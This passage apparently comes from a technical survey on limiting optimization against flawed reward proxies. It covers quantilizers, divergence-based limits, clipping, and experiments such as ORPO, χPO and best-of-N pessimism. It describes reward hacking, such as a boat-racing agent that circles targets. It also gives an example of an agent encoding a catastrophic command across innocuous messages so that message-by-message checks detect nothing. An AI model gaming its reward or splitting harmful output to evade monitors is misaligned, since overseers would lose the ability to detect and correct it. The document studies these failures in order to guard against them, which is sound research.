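Quantilizing whole sequences gives a much smaller gain than quantilizing each step. Suppose the scores of the ten steps are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing from the top tenth at every step raises the total score by 17.5 on average, whereas choosing from the top tenth of whole sequences raises it by 5.5. The difference grows with the number of steps, because the standard deviation of the total grows only as the square root of that number. Over 10,000 decisions with $q = 0.01$, quantilizing the whole sequence gains 0.027 standard deviations per decision, and quantilizing each decision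 separately gains 2.7. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Over a long enough run, they can't have both a useful guarantee for the whole sequence and a useful gain at each step without some further assumption about costs.

The simplest such assumption is that hidden costs are additive, meaning that the total is the sum of the decisions' individual costs, and no decision affects the cost of another. If the decisions are separate tasks, the expected cost of each is at most $1/q$ times the base's, and so is the expected total. Quantilizing ten tasks with $q = 0.1$ then multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most 10, instead of $10^{10}$.

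The cost of a series of actions can far exceed the sum of the costs of the individual actions. Suppose an agent sends 20 routine messages, each with two equally common phrasings, and one pattern of phrasings spells out a command that another computer will carry out, with catastrophic results. The base distribution produces this pattern with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. An agent that quantilizes each message separately with $q = 0.5$ could produce it every time, although no phrasing becomes more than twice as likely as before. Checking the messages one at a time would reveal no cost in any of them. If the agent instead quantilized the whole series with $q = 0.5$, the probability would be at most two in a million.

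### Limits on states instead of sequences

Quantilal control lies between these two treatments. It extends quantilization to Markov decision processes, which are tasks where an agent moves between states and the effect of an action depends only on the current state. It assumes that each state has a hidden penalty that is the same on every visit, and that penalties add up over time, with later ones counting for less.

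Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, discounted in the same way, and let $Z_{\pi_0}(s)$ be the base policy's share. Suppose the base policy's expected penalty is at most $k$. An adversary then does the most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state whose share has grown by the largest factor, just as with single actions. The quantilal policy maximizes what remains after this worst case,

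$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim Z_\pi}[R(s)] - k\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_{\pi_0}(s)},$$

where $R(s)$ is the proxy reward in state $s$. When the discount is geometric (each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before), there is always a best policy that looks only at the current state. It may have to randomize, unlike an ordinary optimal policy. The computing time is polynomial in the size of the problem, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning when the process is known.

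This formulation accounts for repeated exposure. Suppose that a catastrophe is permanent, that the base policy causes one every million steps on average, and that discounting makes the effective horizon 10,000 steps. The base policy's discounted share of time in the catastrophic state is then about 1%. A cap of 100 on the ratio would guarantee almost nothing, and keeping the share below 2% would require a cap of 2.

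Whether quantilal control protects against combinations depends on how the designers define a state. In the example with 20 messages, the penalty depends on the whole pattern of phrasings, so each state has to include every phrasing chosen so far. The final message alone then has about a million possible states, and each additional message doubles that number.

Everitt and colleagues assume a limit on the number of corrupt states instead of a trusted base distribution. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent observes them correctly except in the corrupt states, which can be anywhere. Their simplest agent explores until it has visited every state, picks a state at random among those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there.

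The guarantee for this agent requires that it can remain in any state and that good states are plentiful. Specifically, for every $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states may have a true reward below $\delta$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of states that are corrupt. A fraction of at least $1 - \delta$ of all states should pass the threshold, and in the worst case every corrupt state passes too and is really worth 0. The agent's average true reward is then at least

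$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\delta}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which guarantees a reward of at least $(1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon})^2$. If 0.1% of states are corrupt ($\varepsilon = 0.001$), the agent falls short of the maximum reward by at most about 0.06.

For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ the shortfall is at most 0.002, but the agent may be choosing from as little as the top thousandth of the states, where the chance of picking a corrupt one can be one in a thousand. The average stays high only because the agent can lose no more than 1 by picking a corrupt state. If it could lose a billion, choosing this threshold would be reckless.

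Few tasks let an agent collect rewards by staying in one state, so Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that choose among policies. They point out that sampling from the policies with the highest rewards may not help. If many policies pass through one corrupt state with a high observed reward, the best-scoring policies may all visit that state. This is consistent with the cap on the probability ratio, because if the base distribution weights all policies equally, a state that many policies visit isn't rare and $p$ is already large.

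Their general agent therefore looks for policies that earn their rewards in separate sets of states. It chooses each policy with a probability proportional to the number of states in that policy's set, because an agent that collects rewards in many states is unlikely to find most of them corrupt. The guarantee is weak if the agent must spend most of its time travelling between rewarding states. They describe the agent as a theoretical construction that needs too much data, memory and computation to be used in practice.

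One experiment tested quantilization in a simulated grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and earned an average true reward of at most about 0.03. An agent that chose at random between the corrupt tile and the goals, then stayed put, would average 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. Quantilizing agents with three different thresholds averaged between 0.50 and 0.62 with two goals, and between 0.67 and 0.77 with four. With one goal they averaged only 0.05 to 0.38, which this calculation doesn't explain.

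Only 4% of the tiles were corrupt, but when there was one goal tile, the corrupt tile made up half of the high-scoring options. Comparing the number of corrupt options with the number of good options that score just as high is therefore more useful than comparing it with the total.

### When useful actions are rare too

The same comparison is behind the main objection to quantilizers. People often want an AI system to do things that people seldom manage, so a base distribution of human behaviour will seldom produce them. Let $s$ be the probability that the base distribution produces a successful action. A quantilizer that succeeds reliably needs a $q$ of about $s$ or less, so its worst-case probability of catastrophe is at least about $p/s$.

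| Base probability of success, $s$ | Worst-case probability of catastrophe, $p = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% |

The guarantee in the last row rules nothing out, and a proof or drug that no expert has found may be even rarer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. It also argues that the approach would probably not be competitive even if it were safer, because a quantilizer that works by sampling needs about $1/q$ samples for each decision, or around a million when $q = 10^{-6}$. Training a second model on the selected outputs would reduce this computation but remove the strict cap on the probability ratio.

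A quantilizer with a very small $q$ can also act like a maximizer. Suppose the base distribution resembles random computer code, so that a particular $n$-bit instruction has probability of about $2^{-n}$. If a 20-bit instruction can start an unrestricted search for the highest score, its probability is about one in a million, and a quantilizer with $q = 10^{-6}$ will choose it or something that scores at least as well. A base distribution of human actions is less vulnerable, for the reason MIRI gives about delegation, but this protection weakens as $q$ shrinks.

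A sound defense of quantilizers is that they were never meant for such tasks. The title of Taylor's paper proposes them for "limited optimization", and they should be compared with maximizers rather than with the base model. But this defense means accepting that quantilizers are unsuitable for the hard tasks.

Designers can also try to make success more common. They might supply tools and materials so that many ordinary plans work, or build the base distribution from the behaviour of experts. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent went round in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they expect that a quantilizer could choose from a wide range of winning policies by giving up about 20% of its score. However, the worst case for a reliable quantilizer depends on the ratio of $s$ to $p$.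 More capable base behaviour can make catastrophe more likely along with success, and if both become ten times as likely, the worst case does not change.

Taylor's own answer is targeted impact, which requires the quantilizer to have a low impact within a domain the designers specify, but not overall. According to MIRI, this might provide much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional cost. It would help if all the serious hidden costs were inside the chosen domain and the benefits came from outside it. The designers would need to know enough about where costs arise to choose such a domain, whereas the original guarantee holds wherever they arise.

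Marklund and colleagues provide some support for stopping at moderate optimization. They prove that, under their conditions, an agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes can avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results if its capabilities are limited by the right amount. This suggests that success may become common before catastrophe does. But they limit capability rather than a probability ratio, and a developer who knows that a right amount exists still may not know what it is. Their claim that catastrophe requires competence also supports the objection, since very strong selection is a way to find competent plans.

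The bound would be less strict against a weaker adversary. A developer could train a second model to look for costs and guard only against those that such a model can learn to recognize, rather than against every possible hidden cost. The policy could then raise the probability of apparently harmless actions by more than a factor of $1/q$, but it would have no protection against costs that the second model missed.

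If costs add across steps, quantilizing each step separately can give a useful bound even when success is very rare under the base distribution. Suppose success takes ten steps, each as good as the base distribution's top tenth, so that the base succeeds once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer over whole plans would need $q = 10^{-10}$, and for a catastrophe with base probability $p = 10^{-6}$, its bound $p/q$ would exceed 1 and so guarantee nothing. Quantilizing each step with $q = 0.1$ would achieve the same result, and if each step were a separate task with its own cost, the expected hidden cost would be at most ten times the base's. But a plan that difficult usually succeeds because its steps work together, and harm can also come from the combination of steps, in which case the costs don't add and the tenfold bound doesn't apply.

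## Which tail assumption each kind of limit needs

A cap on the probability ratio keeps the expected error finite whenever the base distribution's own expected error is finite. A KL limit gives no such protection if the error is heavy-tailed. Between these two lies a family of limits based on the Rényi divergence. Write $w = \pi/\pi_0$ for the probability ratio. For any order $a$ above 1, the Rényi divergence is

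$$D_a(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^a].$$

Higher powers of $w$ give more weight to outputs whose probability has risen a lot. The divergence approaches the KL divergence as its order $a$ falls towards 1, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as $a$ goes to infinity. For a given policy, the divergence never falls as the order rises, so a limit of 1 nat is at least as strict at order 4 as at order 2.

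### The condition for each limit

The expected error under the new policy is a weighted average over the base distribution, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[wX]$. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product by averages of powers of its two factors. With $b = a/(a-1)$, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\lvert X\rvert] \;\le\; \left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^a]\right)^{1/a}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\lvert X\rvert^b]\right)^{1/b} = e^{D_a/b}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\lvert X\rvert^b]\right)^{1/b}.$$

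A Rényi limit of order $a$ bounds the expected error if the error has a finite moment of order $a/(a-1)$ under the base distribution. A finite second moment is enough for a limit of order 2, and a finite moment of order 4/3 is enough for a limit of order 4.

Order 2 is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(w-1)^2]$, which equals $e^{D_2} - 1$. Here the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a sharper bound on the change in the error:

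$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(w-1)(X-\mu)] \le \sqrt{\chi^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(X)},$$

where $\mu$ is the error's mean under the base distribution.

For a KL limit, the bound is the Gibbs inequality used earlier for light tails, also known as the Donsker–Varadhan formula. It involves the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda X}$ under the base distribution, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) relates to the entropic risk measure. If that average is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, the inequality gives no bound.

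| Limit on | What the error needs under the base distribution | Bound on the expected error |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Finite $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]$ for some $\lambda > 0$ | $(D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}])/\lambda$ |
| Rényi divergence of order $a$ | Finite moment of order $b = a/(a-1)$ | $e^{D_a/b}\,(\mathbb{E}[\lvert X\rvert^b])^{1/b}$ |
| Chi-squared divergence | Finite variance | $\mu + \sqrt{\chi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}$ |
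| Probability ratio, at most $C$ | Finite mean | $C\,\mathbb{E}[\lvert X\rvert]$ |

Because $V = U - X$, an upper bound on the expected error gives a lower bound on true value. The tail conditions apply to the error, including any hidden damage, not to the scores.

### Power-law errors with exponents 3, 1.5 and 1

A power law whose tail is $x^{-k}$ has finite moments only of orders below $k$. A Rényi limit therefore works when $a/(a-1) < k$, or equivalently when $a > k/(k-1)$.

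The construction from Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues also shows that lower orders fail. It raises the probability of exceeding $t$ from $t^{-k}$ to $c/t$, and the outputs above $t$ then contribute

$$\left(\frac{c}{t}\right)^a \left(t^{-k}\right)^{1-a} = c^a\, t^{\,k(a-1)-a}$$

to $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^a]$. If $k$ is below $a/(a-1)$, the exponent of $t$ is negative, and the cost of the policy shrinks to nothing as $t$ grows. The table gives the divergences, in nats, for the earlier example with $k = 3$ and $c = 10$. The mean rises by about 15 in both columns.

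| Divergence | $t = 10{,}000$ | $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Rényi, order 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 20.7 | 29.9 |

At exponent 3, Rényi limits of order below 1.5 fail in the same way as the KL limit. Order 1.5 also fails, because a policy can raise the mean without limit inside any positive budget by spreading its extra probability over many sizes of error. However, the gain grows only as the cube root of the logarithm of the largest error the policy uses. Orders above 1.5 work, including the chi-squared limit.

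At exponent 1.5 the variance is infinite and the chi-squared limit fails as well. With $c = 10$, the construction raises the mean by about 30 while the chi-squared divergence falls from about 1 at $t = 10{,}000$ to 0.1 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ and 0.01 at $t = 10^8$. Only limits on divergences of order above 3 work. At exponent 1 the base distribution's expected error is already infinite, so even imitating it exactly gives no guarantee.

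| Tail exponent of the error | KL limit | Chi-squared limit | Rényi orders that work | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fails | Works | Above 1.5 | Works |
| 1.5 | Fails | Fails | Above 3 | Works |
| 1 | Fails | Fails | None | Fails |

Lognormal errors and errors with tails like $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ are heavy-tailed but have finite moments of every order. For these errors, a limit on KL divergence fails, but a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 works.

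The order of the Rényi divergence also determines how heavy a tail the optimized policy can have. *What's in a ball?* (2015) makes this point about the related alpha-divergences in the context of statistical model uncertainty, where the choice of alpha essentially fixes the heaviest tail that an alternative model may have. For a power-law base with exponent $k$, a finite Rényi divergence of order $a$ allows power-law tails with any exponent above $k(a-1)/a$. At order 2, a base exponent of 3 allows exponents above 1.5, which all give finite means. A base exponent of 1.5 allows exponents above 0.75, and those below 1 give infinite means. A finite KL divergence allows every positive exponent.

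### The best policy under a Rényi limit

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* works out which policy maximizes expected proxy reward under a Rényi limit. Unless the limit is loose enough to put all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs, the best policy has

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \;\propto\; \max(U(y) - t,\, 0)^{1/(a-1)},$$

with the threshold $t$ chosen so that the policy uses the whole budget. The form comes from a Lagrangian. One more unit of $w$ on an output gains $U$ and costs an amount proportional to $w^{a-1}$, plus a constant for keeping the total probability at 1. Setting gain equal to cost and solving for $w$ gives the formula, and outputs that score below $t$ get no probability.

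At order 2, an output's weight grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds $t$. At order 1.25, it grows as the fourth power of that excess. As the order goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and every output above the threshold gets the same weight, as in the quantilizer. Extreme rewards have limited influence because the weight grows as a power of the score instead of exponentially. The researchers credit the truncation for this, but truncation removes only the outputs below $t$. The result also assumes that the reward has a finite moment of order $a/(a-1)$, the same condition as in Hölder's inequality.

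Their reward bound covers tails that fall at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some $\theta > 0$, which they call sub-Weibull. If the reward has scale $C$ in a suitable sense, its average can rise by at most

$$C\left(2^{1/\theta}\,[D_a + C_{a,\theta}]^{1/\theta} + 2\right),$$

where $C_{a,\theta}$ depends only on the order and the tail. Power laws fall more slowly than any sub-Weibull tail, so the theorem covers none of the three examples above. For those, the guarantee has to come from Hölder's inequality, with a high enough order.

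Even for sub-Weibull rewards, the bound is loose when the policy has hardly moved. With $\theta = 0.5$ and order 2, it permits a rise of more than $8C$ at zero divergence, where Cauchy–Schwarz gives zero. The sub-Weibull bound is more useful for large budgets, because it grows as a power of the divergence, whereas the Cauchy–Schwarz bound grows exponentially with $D_2$. It limits only the proxy reward, so it rules out the runaway scores of catastrophic Goodhart but not hidden damage. Ruling out hidden damage requires a separate assumption about the error.

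Limiting a Rényi divergence also has very different effects from penalizing it. Under the power law with exponent 3 and $\beta = 1$, a policy that produces only outputs scoring above 10,000 gains far more reward than it loses to the KL penalty, as in the earlier example. All of these outputs have the same probability ratio, $10^{12}$, so the Rényi divergence of every order equals the KL divergence, 27.6 nats. Raising the threshold increases the net gain further, so a Rényi penalty of fixed weight has no optimal policy here, whatever its order. A penalty on the chi-squared divergence itself, without the logarithm, is about $10^{12}$ for the same policy. When the reward's variance $\sigma^2$ is finite, Cauchy–Schwarz limits the net gain under that penalty to $\sigma^2/(4\beta)$, or 0.19 in this example.

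The paper's experiments used a Rényi penalty with $\beta = 1$, so they don't test the theorem directly. The runs with scores raised to high powers, described earlier, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for up to 1,500 steps at Rényi orders from 1 (KL) to 10. If the original scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the 8th power gives $\theta = 0.25$. The researchers evaluated the model on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps. At orders 2 to 10, the score from the stronger reward model that stood in for true value generally rose and levelled off, instead of collapsing as it did under KL. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores, instead of raising them to a power, produced the same pattern.

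These runs don't show how much of the improvement comes from the shape of the penalty. Since the divergence never falls as the order rises, keeping $\beta$ at 1 also made the higher-order penalties stronger. A KL run with a larger $\beta$ would help separate the effect of shape from that of strength. The stand-in for true value can also share errors with the reward model used for training, so a plateau in its score doesn't prove that true value has stopped falling.

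In the earlier test with a reward model under attack, the researchers also tried orders 2 and 4. Both produced fewer extreme rewards than KL, and order 4 produced the fewest. The two reward models' scores tended to rise together before levelling off. This is better evidence than the results from artificial powers because the attack itself produced the heavy tail, but another reward model again stood in for true value.

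### Correlated proxies

A chi-squared limit can bound the error and also guarantee a gain in true value. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that proxy reward and true value have a positive correlation $r$ under the base policy. The two can differ by any amount on behaviour the base policy never shows, provided the optimized policy avoids it too.

To derive the bound, measure both quantities in standard deviations from their base averages. The proxy is then $r$ times the true value plus a remainder with variance $1 - r^2$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the remainder's average can rise by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any further rise in the proxy must come from true value, so

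$$\Delta V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta U - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ are the changes in the two averages. With $r = 0.9$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, a policy that raises the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations must raise true value by at least 0.40.

A language model can reweight its outputs freely, so under this assumption, slightly favoring outputs with higher proxy scores always increases true value. If $w = 1 + \epsilon U$, with $U$ in standardized units and $\epsilon$ small enough to keep $w$ positive, true value rises by exactly $r\epsilon$ standard deviations. This requires only finite variances and a lower limit on the scores, not independence or light tails.

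The weak point is that $r$ is hard to know. In the earlier example, an action has probability $10^{-6}$ and hidden cost $10^9$. If proxy and true value otherwise have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, this action raises the standard deviation of true value to a million. If its proxy score is three standard deviations above average, the overall correlation is about −0.003 and the assumption fails. A sample that misses the action would still show a correlation of 0.9.

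For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the divergence to the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking each action in each state. They prove that limits on the action probabilities alone generally can't guarantee an improvement in true value, because small changes at each step can lead to very different states. In their glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step took patients far outside the healthy range. Quantilal control also compares time spent in states, but it limits the largest ratio instead of an average.

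The exact divergence between occupancy measures is hard to compute, so the method, ORPO, trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimates the divergence from its output. The table gives median true rewards over five runs. The chatbot produces one answer per prompt, so occupancy and action limits are the same for it. Its true value was measured with a larger reward model, as a proxy.

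| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The largest improvements over KL on actions came in the glucose and grid tasks, where the agent's actions determine what it faces next, while the chatbot gained only 0.13. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on states alone outperformed chi-squared and every other method, at −10.24. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer couldn't select this way without observing true reward. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked across a wider range of strengths, which matters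 more in practice.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that ORPO's guarantee against an adversarial reward is weak. They compute the worst true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and train against it. In the same standardized units, this gives

$$\Delta V \;\ge\; r\,\Delta U - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\Delta U)^2}.$$

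For the policy in the earlier example, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.40 to 0.46. Both bounds are positive exactly when $\Delta U$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so they guarantee an improvement over the base for the same policies. The size of the guaranteed gain differs, however, so maximizing one bound selects a different policy from maximizing the other.

The worst-case reward is lowest where the probability ratio is high relative to the proxy reward. The adversary that chooses this reward resembles the one in the quantilizer proof, except that it is constrained by a fixed variance instead of a fixed average cost. It can again make the true reward arbitrarily low for behaviour outside the base policy's range. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than ORPO in five environments, as expected, since their method maximizes that quantity. Their policies also had higher average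 rewards and lower variance over a large range of correlations, which is more informative. They add that the method depends heavily on accurate estimates of the occupancy measure.

### Pessimism about a learned reward model

When developers learn a reward model from data, they can often estimate its mean squared error on the base model's outputs. Cauchy–Schwarz then limits the average size of the error under any other policy to

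$$\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X^2]}.$$

A chi-squared penalty allows for how wrong the reward model might be after the policy has moved away from the reference policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this penalty to modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's objective contains the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities, and χPO, the modified method, adds the ratio itself to that logarithm.

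The analysis of χPO assumes that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum $R$, that a standard model of human choice holds, and that the network can represent the optimal policy. Under these assumptions, the best χPO policy has probability ratios of at most about $1 + R/\beta$, while KL allows ratios up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. At $R/\beta = 20$, these limits are about 21 and 485 million. With $n$ comparisons, the bound on χPO's shortfall against any chosen policy is proportional to $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)/n}$, where $\chi^2$ measures how far the chosen policy is from the base. The guarantee for DPO depends instead on the policy that the data cover worst. The constant in χPO's bound grows exponentially with $R$, so the bound is a poor guide to how much data a developer needs.

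One of their examples shows the mechanism. An ordinary action has a base probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare actions each have a base probability of $1/(2n)$, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. All remaining actions have a reward of 0. The $n$ comparisons may well include neither rare action, in which case the reward model can rank the two in the wrong order. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.032$, the KL-regularized policy then takes the worthless rare action more than 99.9% of the time, while the χPO policy takes it 0.8% of the time. Raising $\beta$ helps the KL policy only up to a point, and at the best setting the policy still takes worthless actions about 6% of the time.

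Huang and colleagues compared the methods by training a one-billion-parameter model to summarize text and having GPT-4o judge the summaries against a baseline. A standard setting for DPO is $\beta = 0.05$ with one pass through the data.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
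| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, the difference is within the noise, but χPO fails less badly when the penalty is too weak or training goes on too long.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same idea without retraining the model. Their method, inference-time pessimism, draws a batch of answers from the base model and uses their scores to set a threshold $\lambda$. It then accepts an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds $\lambda$. This approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty and needs samples roughly in proportion to $R/\beta$, while sampling from the KL-regularized policy in this way can need about $e^{R/\beta}$.

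The analysis takes the reward model's root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on the base model's answers as given, again with bounded rewards. Best-of-N has a chi-squared divergence of at most $N - 1$, so its average error can be as large as $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and rewards between 0 and 1, that is 0.1 at $N = 100$ but reaches 1, the whole range of rewards, at $N = 10{,}000$. If the base model covers good answers reasonably well, the best choice of $N$ gives a worst-case shortfall of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and pessimism gives one of order $\varepsilon$. For the same $\varepsilon$, these are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. No method can improve on the second rate. Drawing more samples also can't make pessimism do worse than its guarantee, because $\beta$ controls the caution separately from $N$.

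Huang and colleagues tested both methods on math and science questions with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and a budget of 8,192 samples. On grade-school math with the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and pessimism 12.4%. They caution that many of the differences are not statistically significant, and they used the best $\beta$ for each case. They suspect that right-or-wrong questions understate the benefit of pessimism, because in theory a well-chosen $N$ is already nearly optimal on such tasks.

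### What stricter limits cost

The performance lost under a stricter limit depends on what is held fixed. In the table, every divergence limit is 4.6 nats, the natural logarithm of 100, and the ratio is capped at 100. The third column gives the largest average gain in proxy reward when scores are normally distributed. The last column gives the worst-case probability of a catastrophic action that has a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution.

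| Limit | Moment of the error needed | Largest gain (standard deviations) | Worst-case probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Exponential | 3.0 | 38% |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | 3 | 2.8 | 4.3% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.0% |
| Rényi, order 4 | 4/3 | 2.7 | 0.1% |
| Ratio cap | 1 | 2.7 | 0.01% |

When scores are normally distributed, replacing a KL limit with a ratio cap reduces the possible gain by about 12% and makes the worst case 3,800 times less likely. Most of that improvement comes from replacing KL with a Rényi limit of even modest order. If the developer instead fixes the probability of the worst case at 0.01%, a chi-squared limit allows a gain of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with the earlier figures of 0.027 for KL and 2.7 for the ratio cap.

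A stricter limit gives up far more value when the high scores are both extreme and accurate. Under the power law with exponent 3, any KL budget allows an unlimited rise in the average score, whereas a chi-squared limit of 1 allows a rise of at most 0.87. If the high scores reflect real value, the chi-squared limit gives up most of it, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether they do.

When successes are rare under the base policy, the quantilizer's guarantee weakens and the other limits must be loose too. A policy that reliably produces an outcome with base probability $s$ has a divergence of at least $\log(1/s)$ at every order. If the limit on the order-$a$ divergence is set to $\log(1/s)$, a catastrophe with base probability $p$ can reach a probability of about $(p/s)^{(a-1)/a}$. For $s = 10^{-4}$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, that is 10% at order 2, compared with a bound of $p/s$, or 1%, under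 a ratio cap.

The stricter divergences are also harder to monitor. In the first power-law example, the policy's chi-squared divergence is about a million, but nearly all of it comes from one in a thousand of its outputs. A developer who estimates the divergence from 100 outputs has a 90% chance of seeing none of these and concluding that the policy has barely moved. Best-of-N and quantilizers that sample directly from the base model avoid this problem because their construction caps the divergence, so nobody has to measure it.

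## What bounding or clipping the reward does and does not fix

Developers can change the reward instead of limiting the policy. If no output can score above 1, no policy can average more than 1, so Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues no longer applies to the score.

With a bounded reward, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in the average score. If scores lie between 0 and $B$, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise to $B\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, which is 0.1 for $B = 1$ and a divergence of 0.02 nats. But $B$ has to be low for the limit to be useful. Under the power law with tail $x^{-3}$, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average score by about 0.18 if scores are clipped at 10, and by about 10 if they are clipped at 10,000.

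A ceiling also turns a KL penalty into a cap on the probability ratio. The optimal policy gives output $y$ a ratio of $e^{U(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the base average of $e^{U/\beta}$. If scores lie between 0 and 1, $Z$ is at least 1, so no ratio exceeds $e^{1/\beta}$. If a share $s$ of the base distribution scores at least as high as $y$, then $Z$ is also at least $s\,e^{U(y)/\beta}$. Therefore

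$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \le \min\!\left(e^{1/\beta},\ \frac{1}{s}\right).$$

Taylor's bound on hidden cost then holds with this cap in place of $1/q$. The bound applies only to the exact optimum, because other policies with the same KL divergence can have much larger ratios.

### A capped reward with uncapped damage

Suppose that 1% of the base model's outputs score 1 and the rest score 0. One of the high-scoring outputs has a base probability of $10^{-6}$ and causes $10^9$ units of damage that the score does not reflect. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes every high-scoring output 99.6 times as likely. The average score rises from 0.01 to 0.996, and the expected damage rises from 1,000 to about 99,600. If the damage were a thousand times worse, the rewards, the divergence and the policy would all stay the same, and the expected damage would be about 100 million.

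The result is worse if the harmful output is the only one that scores 1. Its reward is then $10\beta$ above that of every other output, so, as in the earlier calculation, the optimal policy produces it 2.2% of the time, and the expected loss is about 22 million. A ceiling therefore protects best when many harmless outputs also reach it, because they share the extra probability.

Theorem 1 still applies to the damage itself when the score is capped. If hidden costs are heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some policies with almost no KL divergence from it have an arbitrarily high expected cost. Capping the score only removes the incentive to find these policies, because worse damage no longer comes with a higher score.

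### Rescaling and ties

Squashing the scores with a strictly increasing function keeps their order but changes their sizes, which the KL-regularized optimum depends on. Quantilizers and best-of-N use only ranks, so they choose as before. But clipping gives every output above the ceiling the same score, so those outputs can no longer be ranked against each other.

The table shows all three methods on a base model that gives answer A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. In the second row, each score $U$ becomes $U/(1+U)$. In the third, scores above 2 become 2. Ties are broken at random.

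| Scores of A, B and C | C under KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | C under quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | C under best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 10 | 98.6% | 100% | 63% |
| 0.50, 0.67, 0.91 | 1.5% | 100% | 63% |
| 1, 2, 2 | 2.3% | 10% | 10% |

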